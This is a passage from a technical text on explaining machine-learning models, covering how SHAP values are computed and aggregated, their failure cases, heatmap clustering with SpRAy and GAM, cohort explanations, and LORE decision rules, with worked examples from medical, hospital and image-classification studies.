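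Doing this separately for every set S is impractical, because 79 features give about 6 × 10²³ sets. TreeExplainer instead goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of all sets that would reach each branch. It does this separately for each set size, because the weight in the Shapley formula depends on the size. The running time then grows with T·L·D² instead of T·L·M·2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, D the greatest depth and M the number of features. Explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features takes 0.08 seconds.

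The alternative is to estimate the values from a sample of feature sets. For one of the medical datasets described below, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that accurate estimates would take almost two days of computing, and more than three years if they included interactions between pairs of features. Faster estimates can be inaccurate. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the standard SHAP software with exact values on 3,200 inputs from six small datasets. The software put all the features in the right order for only 113 inputs.

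TreeExplainer has no such error, but it is exact only for its own v, which weights branches by training counts. This is one of several ways to define the expected output when some features are unknown. If a composite made from these values is misleading, the cause must be the choice of v, what the Shapley formula measures, or the combining rule.

### The average and what it hides

The most common composite is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's values over n inputs:

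I_i = (1/n) · Σ_x |φ_i(x)|

We have to drop the signs before averaging because the signed values cancel. If v(S) is the true expected output given the features in S, and we average over the same population that defines v, then every v(S) averages to the overall mean output. Each feature's SHAP value is built from differences between these v(S), so it averages to zero. In Model A, fever gets 30, 10, −30 and −10 on the four kinds of patient, which average to zero. Its mean absolute value is 20, the same as for cough. In Model B, the mean absolute values are 20 for fever and 25 for cough, which is a sensible ranking.

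Lundberg and colleagues also tested the ranking on 1,000 simulated datasets with 200 features, where features acted in combination and the researchers knew which ones mattered. The mean absolute Shapley value found more of the true features than two older measures, gain and permutation. Gain adds up the reductions in error at each split, while permutation shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the model becomes.

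They write that averaging keeps the theoretical guarantees of SHAP values, but this is not quite right for consistency, which compares the signed values of two models on one input. If a change to the model raises a feature's SHAP value from −30 to −10, consistency holds but the absolute value falls. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that the mean absolute value will rise when a feature matters more. The same confusion appears in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a hospital study that uses TreeExplainer and lists as a strength of SHAP that explanations "can be consistently aggregated across multiple predictions."

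An average also can't distinguish a large, rare effect from a small, common one. A feature that adds 2 to the output for one person in 100 and nothing for the rest has the same mean as one that adds 0.02 for everybody. A summary plot avoids this by giving each feature a row and each person a dot in that row, positioned by the person's SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value.

The first medical study shows how averages can hide large effects on a few people. Lundberg and colleagues used a US health survey from the early 1970s that recorded 79 features for each of 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had died by 1992. They trained boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the logarithm of a person's risk of death. Age had the highest mean absolute Shapley value. Sex came second, with being male rather than female adding about 0.6 to the predicted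 log risk, roughly the effect of seven extra years of age. Blood protein ranked low, but the summary plot showed a long tail of people whose high blood protein sharply raised their predicted risk. Many other measurements had similar tails, all on the side of higher risk. Someone who used the averages to choose which blood tests to drop might have dropped one that matters a great deal to a few patients.

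### Dependence plots and interactions

A dependence plot shows a feature's SHAP value against the feature's value, with one dot per input. The dots lie on a single curve if the feature's effect doesn't depend on other features, and spread out vertically if it does.

In the switch model from the first section, the switch is on for 70% of inputs, and x1 is again assumed to average zero and vary independently of the switch. With the switch on, x1 gets a SHAP value of 0.7 times x1 and the switch gets 0.3 times x1. With the switch off, they get −0.3 and −0.7 times x1. So SHAP values, unlike the slopes, attribute part of the output to the switch, and the mean absolute values for x1 and the switch are in the ratio 0.58 to 0.42. These two figures don't show that the switch reverses the effect of x1. The dependence plot for x1 does, because its dots form two lines, one rising and one falling, and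 colouring them by the switch shows which line belongs to which setting. Neither line has the true slope of 1 or −1, because part of the effect is attributed to the switch.

TreeExplainer can also compute SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from the effects it has jointly with each other feature. For the switch model, x1's own effect is 0.4 times x1 on every input. The slope of 0.4 is the misleading average from before, but the interaction values show how far each input departs from that average.

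In the mortality study, the dependence plot for systolic blood pressure showed risk starting to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg, as doctors already knew. Among people with a reading of 180, the effect on the predicted log risk ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, mostly because high blood pressure raised the prediction more for younger people. The interaction values for age and sex showed that the gap between men and women was widest at about 60. This change is hard to see without those values because men have a higher predicted risk at every age.

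The second study used 333 features from 10,745 clinic visits by 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease. The model predicted whether a patient's kidneys would fail within four years. Here predicted risk began to climb at a blood pressure of about 125. A high white blood cell count raised the prediction more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was also high. Lundberg and colleagues connect this with evidence that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function. Their suggestion is reasonable, but the plot shows only how the model combines the two measurements.

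### Grouping people and monitoring a model

SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, so we can compare a value for weight with a value for age. We can therefore group people by their attributions instead of their raw measurements, which groups people whose predictions are similar for similar reasons. Grouping heatmaps works in much the same way for images. In the mortality study, the groups included people with high blood pressure at an early age, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people. For the kidney patients, the two main directions of variation in the attributions matched blood creatinine and protein in the urine, the two standard measures of kidney disease. Plotting the raw data in the same way did not show this pattern.

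Doctors would recognise these groups, which is a useful check on the method but weak evidence that it can discover anything new. The third study is stronger evidence of that. It used data on 147,000 hospital procedures, with 2,185 features, and a model that predicted how long each procedure would take. Lundberg and colleagues trained the model on the first year of data and then ran it on the next three years, as if the hospital had been using it. They applied the Shapley formula to the model's loss, the size of its error on each procedure, so a positive value meant that a feature made the prediction worse. They then plotted each feature's values over time.

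For their first test, they planted an error on purpose. From a point two-thirds of the way into the records, room 6 carried the label of room 13 and room 13 that of room 6. The model's overall error did not visibly change, because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms. But in the plot for room 6, the values jumped from helpful to harmful exactly where the labels were swapped.

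The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not planted. Errors due to the "general anesthesia" feature rose briefly soon after the training period, and the researchers traced this to a broken link in the electronic records that had left a field blank. The feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, reduced the model's error at first but gradually came to increase it. The hospital had meanwhile adopted new catheters and hired specialised staff, so the procedure had become much shorter than it was in the training data. People could verify both causes outside the model, which is better evidence than a plausible interpretation of a plot.

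### A local bias that averaging keeps

Before TreeExplainer, the usual way to explain a single prediction from a set of trees was an unpublished method by Saabas. Like Shapley values, it credits each feature with the change in the expected output, but it considers only the order in which the tree splits on the features. Model A splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms the method assigns 20 to fever and 40 to cough. Model B splits on cough first, so the method assigns 40 to fever and 25 to cough. Cough matters more in Model B, but its Saabas value is lower there.

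Surprisingly, the mean absolute Saabas values equal the mean absolute SHAP values in both of these models. A feature at the second split gets a Saabas value of 40 or −40 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, so its mean absolute value is 20. The Saabas bias is toward the lower split on some inputs and toward the upper split on others, and here the two cancel.

This doesn't always happen. For example, a tree might output 1 if a patient has exactly one of the two symptoms and 0 otherwise, and split on fever first. The expected output is 0.5 whether or not the patient has a fever, so the Saabas value of fever is zero for every patient. The value of cough is always 0.5 or -0.5. In the global ranking, cough scores 0.5 and fever scores 0, though the output depends on both in the same way. SHAP gives each of them 0.25. A larger dataset would not help, because averaging removes only errors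 that differ in direction or size from one input to the next. Neither symptom helps predict the output without the other, so both look equally good to split on first for a learning algorithm that picks the best split at each step, and which one appears useless may be down to chance.

Gain has a related fault because it also depends on the order of the tree's splits. In Model B, the split on cough reduces the average squared error by 625 and the later split on fever reduces it by 800, so gain ranks fever first. Using many trees can help if they split in different orders. Lundberg and colleagues prove that with infinitely many completely random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, the Saabas values equal the SHAP values. But real models have finitely many trees, and learning algorithms do not choose splits at random.

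### How to represent an absent feature

A model needs a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a way to handle the unknown ones. There are two main options. The observational version averages the model's output over inputs that match the known features, which preserves correlations. The interventional version keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others from randomly chosen inputs, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic.

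Interventional and observational Shapley values can differ for the same model. In the switch model from the first section, the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, and the model ignores the lamp. Suppose the switch is on and x1 = 1, so the output is 1. The interventional values are 0.7 for x1, 0.3 for the switch and 0 for the lamp. The observational values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because the lamp is as informative as the switch. The interventional values are better for finding out what the model uses, but computing them requires running the model on inputs where the lamp is lit and the switch is off, which never occur. TreeExplainer's default lies between the two. It always gives zero to a feature on which no tree splits, but its branch weights reflect some of the correlations in the training data.

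*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes that SHAP gets all its stability properties from v. It also proves that exact Shapley values can violate a condition on redundant features, which requires two features to get matching explanations as they become indistinguishable. The interventional values violate this condition because the lamp and the switch always agree in the data but get 0 and 0.3. These values are right for someone who wants to know what the model computes, but wrong for someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the output.

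### Features that matter but score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that irrelevant features should score zero and that relevant features should have nonzero scores.

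Their example has three yes-or-no features. If x1 is 1, the output equals x2, and if x1 is 0, the output equals x3. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and fixing either x1 and x2 or x2 and x3 guarantees it. Each feature is in at least one of these minimal sets, so all three are relevant, but the Shapley value of x1 is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the only minimal set that guarantees it is x1 and x2. This makes x3 irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

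Averaging partly fixes this problem. Over all eight possible inputs, x1 has a mean absolute Shapley value of 1/8, so it no longer looks useless. But it ranks last, because the other two features have 1/4 each. This ranking still disagrees with Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance, by which x1 is relevant to all eight predictions and each of the others to only six.

One reply is that the Shapley value and relevance measure different things. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a smaller example that shows the difference. When x1 is 1, the model outputs 1 whatever x2 is. When x1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 if x2 is 1 and −0.5 if x2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/4, although fixing x1 alone guarantees the output. Revealing x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but revealing it after x2 lowers the expected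 output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. The zero is correct as an average change in expectation, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that x1 has no influence. Taking absolute values before averaging over inputs can't undo the cancellation, because it happens when each local value is computed.

Létoffé and colleagues, two of whom had raised the original objection, now blame the choice of v, not the Shapley formula. They propose a v that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. With this v, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. However, computing the scores is NP-hard for some classes of model where the usual values are quick to compute. A faster version replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction to be explained and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees with 112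 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times. The faster version never did, although in theory it could. The criticism has also had some effect outside this group. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about database queries, cites the doubts about SHAP and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

These examples are all tiny functions, and the researchers found several of them by searching for failures. The examples prove that a low SHAP value does not rule out influence, but they do not show how often this happens in large trained models.

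### Importance for the output and for accuracy

A feature can strongly affect a model's output and still make its predictions worse, as the ablation feature did by the end of the hospital data. The model had not changed and still used the feature in the same way, so SHAP values for its output would not have revealed the problem.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. It defines v(S) as how much the model's expected loss falls when it has the features in S, then applies the Shapley formula once. A feature that the model has learned to use by mistake can have a large mean absolute SHAP value but a SAGE value of zero or below.

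SAGE also avoids a problem with the combining rule. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of values of v, so averaging the Shapley values of many inputs gives the same result as averaging v first and applying the formula once. If each input's v measures the reduction in loss on that input, the plain average of the local values equals the global value. The signs can be kept because a useful feature lowers the loss more often than it raises it, so the average does not vanish. Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the equality, so the mean absolute SHAP value cannot be interpreted in the same way.

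### When is it safe to discard a feature?

Researchers in many sciences use the mean absolute SHAP value to separate important features from unimportant ones. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) studied the interventional version and found that a small value, even one of exactly zero, does not mean that the model can do without the feature.

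In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counterexample, all the data lie on a ring in a plane. The model's output varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. Interventional SHAP values also depend on the model's output inside and around the ring, where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose those outputs so that the contributions to the first feature's SHAP value cancel.

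The same thing can happen with just four data points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model f = x1 · (1 − 4·x2²). On these points the output always equals x1, yet x2 gets all the credit. At the point (1, 0), if we reveal x1 first, x2 comes from a random data point. Half the time it is 0 and the output is 1, and half the time it is 1 or −1 and the output is −3, so the expected output falls from 0 to −1. If we reveal x1 second, the expected output rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of these two changes, which is 0, and it is also 0 at the other three points.

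Someone could exploit this on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Slack and others used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. Each feature keeps its range of values, but the correlations between features disappear, and artificial inputs fill the empty regions. In the four-point example, a quarter of the shuffled population lies at corners such as (1, 1), where the SHAP value of x1 is 2 or −2. The mean absolute SHAP value of x1 therefore rises from 0 to 0.5.

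Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of this larger region, the model does not depend on the feature anywhere in it, including on the real data. They also prove a bound for small values. Suppose the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1. If the feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled population is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with an average squared error below d²ε. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to estimate SHAP values for any kind of model, with an extra term for how far its estimates are from converging. This bound holds even if the estimates are far from the true Shapley values.

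The bound is loose when there are many features. Always predicting 0.5 uses no features and gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if d²ε is below 0.25. This requires ε to be below 0.0025 with ten features, and below about 0.00004 with the 79 features in the mortality data. The bound also applies to the average error over shuffled inputs, so the error on real inputs could be larger if they make up only a small part of the shuffled inputs.

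The guarantee also applies only when the value after shuffling is small, which is a reason to discard the feature. A large value may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a patient with anaemia and a normal red blood cell level. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, because better methods exist. They offer the shuffle to people who already use SHAP for this, and they observe that most scientists are careful and use the averages mainly to study the highest-ranked features.

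## Grouping heatmaps to find a model's strategies: SpRAy

An image classifier may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails. Averaging the heatmaps of many ships hides this difference and shows only that the middle of the picture matters. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduces Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that each group can show a different way of reaching the same answer. The paper uses SpRAy mainly to catch models that are right for a bad reason, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

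### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A neural network computes its output in layers, and each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer below. LRP starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

R_j is the score of neuron j in the higher layer, and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically neuron i's activation times the weight of the connection. If a neuron has a score of 6 and two lower neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, LRP passes 4 and 2 down to them. At the input layer, every pixel has a score, and these scores add up to the model's output.

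LRP therefore divides up the output itself, while a gradient describes how the output would change if the pixels changed. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on networks trained to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. As the networks learned this tactic during training, the LRP scores on the tunnel rose, but the gradient maps never highlighted it.

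Many ways of dividing a score add up to the right total, so a correct total does not guarantee that a heatmap is faithful. LRP itself has several versions. Some treat positive and negative contributions separately, and one ignores the contributions and divides the score evenly.

### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy starts with the heatmaps of many images of one class, such as all the horses in a test set. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and added up the scores in each cell. This gives all the heatmaps the same shape and makes them quicker to compare. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 produced much the same groups.

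The next step links each heatmap to the k others most similar to it. They set k to log n for n heatmaps, which is about 7 for 1,000 heatmaps. A method called spectral clustering then looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them. It uses the matrix

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and D has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal.

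The eigenvalues of L suggest how many groups there are. To see why, give each heatmap i a number v_i. Multiplying L by this list of numbers on both sides gives

vᵀLv = Σ (v_i − v_j)²

with the sum running over all linked pairs. The result is zero only if every two linked heatmaps have the same number. If the links connect all the heatmaps, directly or indirectly, they must all share one number. If the heatmaps fall into three separate pieces, we can choose a number for each piece freely. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is therefore the number of separate pieces.

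Suppose there are six heatmaps, A to F, where A, B and C are all linked to each other, and so are D, E and F. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean there are two separate pieces. If we add a link between C and D, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called the eigengap, still suggests two groups with few links between them. Real heatmaps rarely fall into completely separate pieces, so in practice people look for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, though the jump disappears when groups overlap heavily.

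An ordinary clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to group the heatmaps, and a person looks at examples from each group to work out what they have in common. Many people also plot the heatmaps in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered some of the images to check whether the model's output changed as their interpretation predicted, though this step is not strictly part of SpRAy.

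### Four ways to recognise a horse

They tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5% and the network 81.6%, so the scores gave no reason to think the two models worked differently.

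Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when the heatmaps split easily. For this comparison they used a version of L that allows for the different numbers of images in each class. Horses came first for the Fisher vector classifier, and the eigenvalues pointed to four groups:

- images where the classifier relied on the horse and rider
- images where it relied on hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
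- portrait-format images where it relied on a source tag, a line of text crediting the website the photograph came from
- landscape-format images where it relied on the same kind of tag.

About a fifth of the horse images had a tag. The images themselves formed a single group, as did the neural network's heatmaps for them. The four groups therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier works and not just differences between the images.

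The researchers already knew about the tag from looking through heatmaps by hand, so for horses the experiment shows that SpRAy can recover a mode that people have already found. It also shows that the number of groups can differ from the number of cues. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, and the tag falls in different cells in portrait and landscape pictures, so one cue produced two groups. A cue that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

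Boats had the next-lowest second eigenvalue. The Fisher vector classifier recognised them by the water around and below them, and the boat itself often counted as evidence against "boat" because it covered the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. It recognised aeroplanes partly by a plain background in the upper half of the picture, a strategy that was easier to see on the t-SNE map than in the eigenvalues.

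SpRAy's new finding was about the neural network, which accepts only square images. Lapuschkin and colleagues had extended each photograph to a square by copying the pixels along its edges outwards. For a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this adds bands of plain blue at the top and bottom. Among the network's aeroplane heatmaps, SpRAy found a small group with high scores along these edges. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this pattern.

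### Why altered images are better evidence than groups

SpRAy groups heatmaps that look alike. If LRP makes the same mistake on similar images, their heatmaps can form a clear group based on something the model does not use. Altering an image and running the model again avoids this problem because the result does not depend on LRP.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier stopped classifying it as a horse. The neural network's output hardly changed, so erasing the tag had not simply spoiled the picture. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse." These tests show that a tag can change the classification, but they used too few images to show how often it does.

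The researchers tested the effect of the aeroplane padding on the whole test set. Instead of copying the edge pixels to make each image square, they mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it, or padded it with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five methods lowered the average "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane images. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour.

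On its own, the drop caused by noise is not very convincing, because noisy borders were new to the network and might have lowered its scores for that reason alone. Pictures without aeroplanes provide stronger evidence, since padding them with a suitable plain colour raised their "aeroplane" score. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 landscape-format pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait-format ones, which need it at the sides. This matches the heatmaps, where the high scores were mostly at the top and bottom. Still, the network relied only partly on padding to recognise aeroplanes, since most of the positive heatmap scores for that class fell on the aeroplane itself.

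The evidence about hurdles is weaker. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that both models recognised more of the horses in pictures with hurdles than in pictures without them. This doesn't establish that both models rely on hurdles, because the horse in pictures with hurdles is often also in mid-jump and facing the camera. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, and only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The conclusion that the two models differ here therefore depends on trusting LRP. Erasing the hurdles, as the researchers erased the tag, would be a more direct test.

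### GAM and the size of each group

In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) group attributions for tabular data, where each column has its own meaning. For each group, their method, Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), reports one typical attribution and the share of inputs in the group, which SP-LIME does not do.

GAM first drops the signs of each attribution and rescales it so that its values add up to 1. With slopes as attributions, this merges the two modes of the switch model. GAM then compares attributions by how they rank the features. One of its two distance measures is

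d = Σ w_i · w_j, summed over all pairs of features that the two attributions rank in opposite orders

where w_i is feature i's share in one attribution multiplied by its share in the other. A disagreement about two important features therefore counts for more than a disagreement about two minor ones.

This measure can place nearly identical explanations farther apart than almost opposite ones. Suppose one loan applicant's attribution is 0.51 for income and 0.49 for debts, and another's is 0.49 and 0.51. These nearly identical explanations have a distance of about 0.062. Attributions of 0.95 and 0.05 for one applicant and 0.05 and 0.95 for the other are almost opposite, but each w is only 0.0475 and the distance is about 0.002. Two attributions that rank the features in the same order have a distance of zero, however different their values are. GAM's other measure, which uses squared differences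 in rank, behaves the same way in these examples.

GAM forms the groups with K-medoids, an algorithm that picks K of the attributions as centres and assigns every other attribution to the nearest one. Each group's typical attribution is therefore the local explanation of a real input, whereas an average may not match the explanation of any input. The user chooses K and can use a score that compares similarity within and between groups to help decide.

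Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A helped predict the answer for half of the inputs, and only B did for the other half. They trained a small neural network and explained 2,000 test inputs with LIME, and GAM split the explanations into groups of 953 and 1,047. The typical attribution gave A 93% of the importance in one group and B 95% in the other. When A was the useful feature for 75% of inputs, A's group contained 72% of the inputs. This is an easy test, because with two features GAM only has to sort the attributions by which feature ranks higher.

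The group sizes also depended on the local method. With integrated gradients, which explains an input by comparing it with a neutral baseline input, the evenly divided data gave groups of 610 and 1,390. With DeepLIFT, a related method, the sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline. A share of 30% or 50% therefore describes the attributions, and it reflects the model only as accurately as the attributions do.

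Choosing the number of groups needs similar care. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, GAM produced three groups of DeepLIFT attributions, but the two largest, which together contained 85% of the inputs, had the same top five features with similar weights. In a survey, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with SP-LIME and split about evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

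### Cohort explanations

Neither SpRAy nor GAM gives a simple rule for assigning new inputs to groups. Both form groups by comparing explanations, so placing a new loan applicant requires first computing an explanation and then finding the group it resembles. Two very different applicants can also end up in the same group because their explanations are alike.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cohort explanations. Each cohort has a central input, and every input belongs to the cohort whose centre is nearest. The algorithm searches for centres that make the explanations within each cohort as similar as possible. It compares explanations to judge a grouping, but assigns each input to a cohort using only the input's features.

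CohEx also changes the local explanations. A SHAP value compares an input with a background dataset, and if that dataset covers the whole population, a cohort's explanation depends partly on how the model handles inputs outside it. CohEx therefore recomputes every explanation using only the inputs in the same cohort. It starts from random centres, assigns the inputs to them, recomputes the explanations, looks for better centres and repeats until the grouping stops improving. It then starts again from other random centres and keeps the best result.

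In the switch model, SHAP attributes part of the output to the switch when the background is the whole population. If the background contains only inputs with the switch on, x1 gets the full value and the switch gets zero. The explanation then has the correct slope of 1, and the switch appears only in the description of which inputs belong to the cohort.

To test whether the explanations were local, Meng and colleagues replaced some of the model's outputs outside a cohort with random ones and measured how much the cohort's explanation changed. On a bike-rental dataset, the change was 0.50 for CohEx and between 2.5 and 3.6 for three methods that compute the local explanations only once. Explanations within a cohort also varied less with CohEx (0.32, compared with 0.48 to 1.16 for the other three). This second comparison slightly favors CohEx, because CohEx can reduce the variation by changing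 the explanations as well as by choosing better groups.

CohEx's weak point is that its cohorts change from run to run. Meng and colleagues measured the agreement between repeated runs on the same data with an index that is 100% for identical groupings and about zero for unrelated ones. CohEx scored between 33% and 44% on three datasets. A method that splits the inputs with a decision tree scored 47% on one of them and 100% on the other two. Another run of CohEx might therefore group the same applicant with different people.

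One of the three datasets contained images of handwritten digits. Meng and colleagues point out that distances between heatmaps are meaningful for this dataset because the digits are cropped and centred. SpRAy's cell-by-cell comparison also relies on this kind of alignment, which most photographs lack.

### SpRAy with very small groups

Mistakes in grouping images matter most to people who want to repair a model, because many repair methods need to know which training images contain the misleading cue. Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to get these labels from SpRAy and compared them with the true ones.

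They used five image tasks, four of them in two versions, for nine settings in total. Those eight versions had only 800 training images, and the cue nearly always went with one answer. A model has to get the exceptions right to show that it isn't using the cue, but these minority groups had just 8 training images and 2 validation images. The remaining task used microscope images of ovarian follicles and was less extreme, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

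| What the model should recognise | Misleading cue | Usable labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | In both versions |
| A smiling face | How opaque a watermark is | In one of two versions |
| Blond hair | Gender | In neither version |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of each hospital's images | In one of two versions |
| Maturity of a follicle | Size of the follicle | Yes |

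Delzer and Bender report no repairs based on SpRAy's labels for the remaining four settings because the labels were not good enough. Some of the labels they did use were also poor. The labels for the squares were almost perfect, but in the smiling task, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy put in one of the minority groups belonged there.

Delzer and Bender had expected better results on the smiling task, since SpRAy's best-known success also involved a kind of watermark. But the tag on the horse photographs was either present or absent, whereas their watermark was in every picture and only its opacity varied. They also suggest that the minority groups may have been too small and too varied to share a recognisable pattern of heatmaps, and that clustering algorithms perform poorly on groups of such unequal size. A cue as complex as gender, which involves hair, make-up, chin shape and many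 other features, makes clustering even harder. If an unusual mode is missing from the sample, no clustering algorithm can find it.

SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by something else. In the tissue samples, it picked out a few images that had a black bar across them and happened to share the same answer. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. The models may have learned these features as real shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this with and did not pursue it. Their results therefore show that SpRAy often missed the cue they were looking for, but not that the groups it found were wrong.

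Getting usable labels took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced them, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries of the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. Of the many settings they tried, the most important was which layer of the network they took the attributions from. A middle layer worked best for the squares, and layers near the output usually worked best for the other tasks. The heatmaps had to be consistent within a group and different between groups, and those that looked clear to a person did not reliably give good groups. Delzer and Bender also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same results.

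They then used the labels with four repair methods in the five settings that had them. They measured success by average group accuracy, which gives small groups the same weight as large ones. SpRAy's labels gave worse results than the true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons and better results in five. The largest losses came with RR-ClArC, a method that retrains the network to react less to the cue. On the follicles, it reached 79.8% with the true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's, below the unrepaired model's 72.5%.

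Wrong labels were only one cause. On one version of the squares task, SpRAy's labels were at least 98% accurate in every group, but the accuracy of another repair method still fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. Delzer and Bender chose between many repaired versions of each model by their accuracy on the validation images, and when a minority group has only two images, that choice depends heavily on luck. In the smiling task, one version trained with RR-ClArC and SpRAy's labels was about as good as the best version trained with the true labels, but they did not select it because the validation images had wrong labels too.

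Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no group labels, gave the best results, with the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. It alters each image until the model changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. Bender helped to develop the method. The teacher in these experiments was a second model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have.

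## Merging local rules into one rule set: GLocalX and GloVE

A rule makes clear which new inputs it applies to, unlike a group of heatmaps. "If income is at least 38,000, approve" applies to anyone who earns that much, so a set of rules can work as a composite explanation that makes predictions. But thousands of local rules overlap and contradict each other, and merging them can extend a rule to inputs for which there is no evidence.

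### How LORE finds a local rule

A local decision rule lists conditions that must all hold and the output that follows. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which finds one such rule for each input. In one example, a model has refused a loan application from a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800.

LORE first makes 1,000 artificial applicants who resemble the clerk, aiming for half that the model refuses and half that it approves. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the clerk, swaps feature values between copies, changes some values at random and keeps the copies with the highest score:

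score = [1 if the model gives the wanted output] + (1 − distance from the clerk) − [1 if identical to the clerk]

After ten rounds, many of the artificial applicants lie close to the boundary between refusal and approval. LORE trains a small decision tree on them, and the conditions along the clerk's path through the tree form the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse." LORE also looks for the paths to approval with the fewest conditions that the clerk doesn't meet. It finds two, one requiring an income above 900 and the other a different type of job.

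The tree can disagree with the model on the input it is meant to explain. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the trees agreed almost perfectly with the models on the artificial neighbours (a score of 0.99), but they matched the model's output for the defendant being explained only 94% of the time. The other rules, about 6%, explained a decision the model had not made.

A LORE rule also applies outside the neighbourhood it came from. The artificial applicants all resemble the clerk, but the rule doesn't require that resemblance. It applies to every young clerk with a low income, including one with a large inheritance, whom the model might treat differently.

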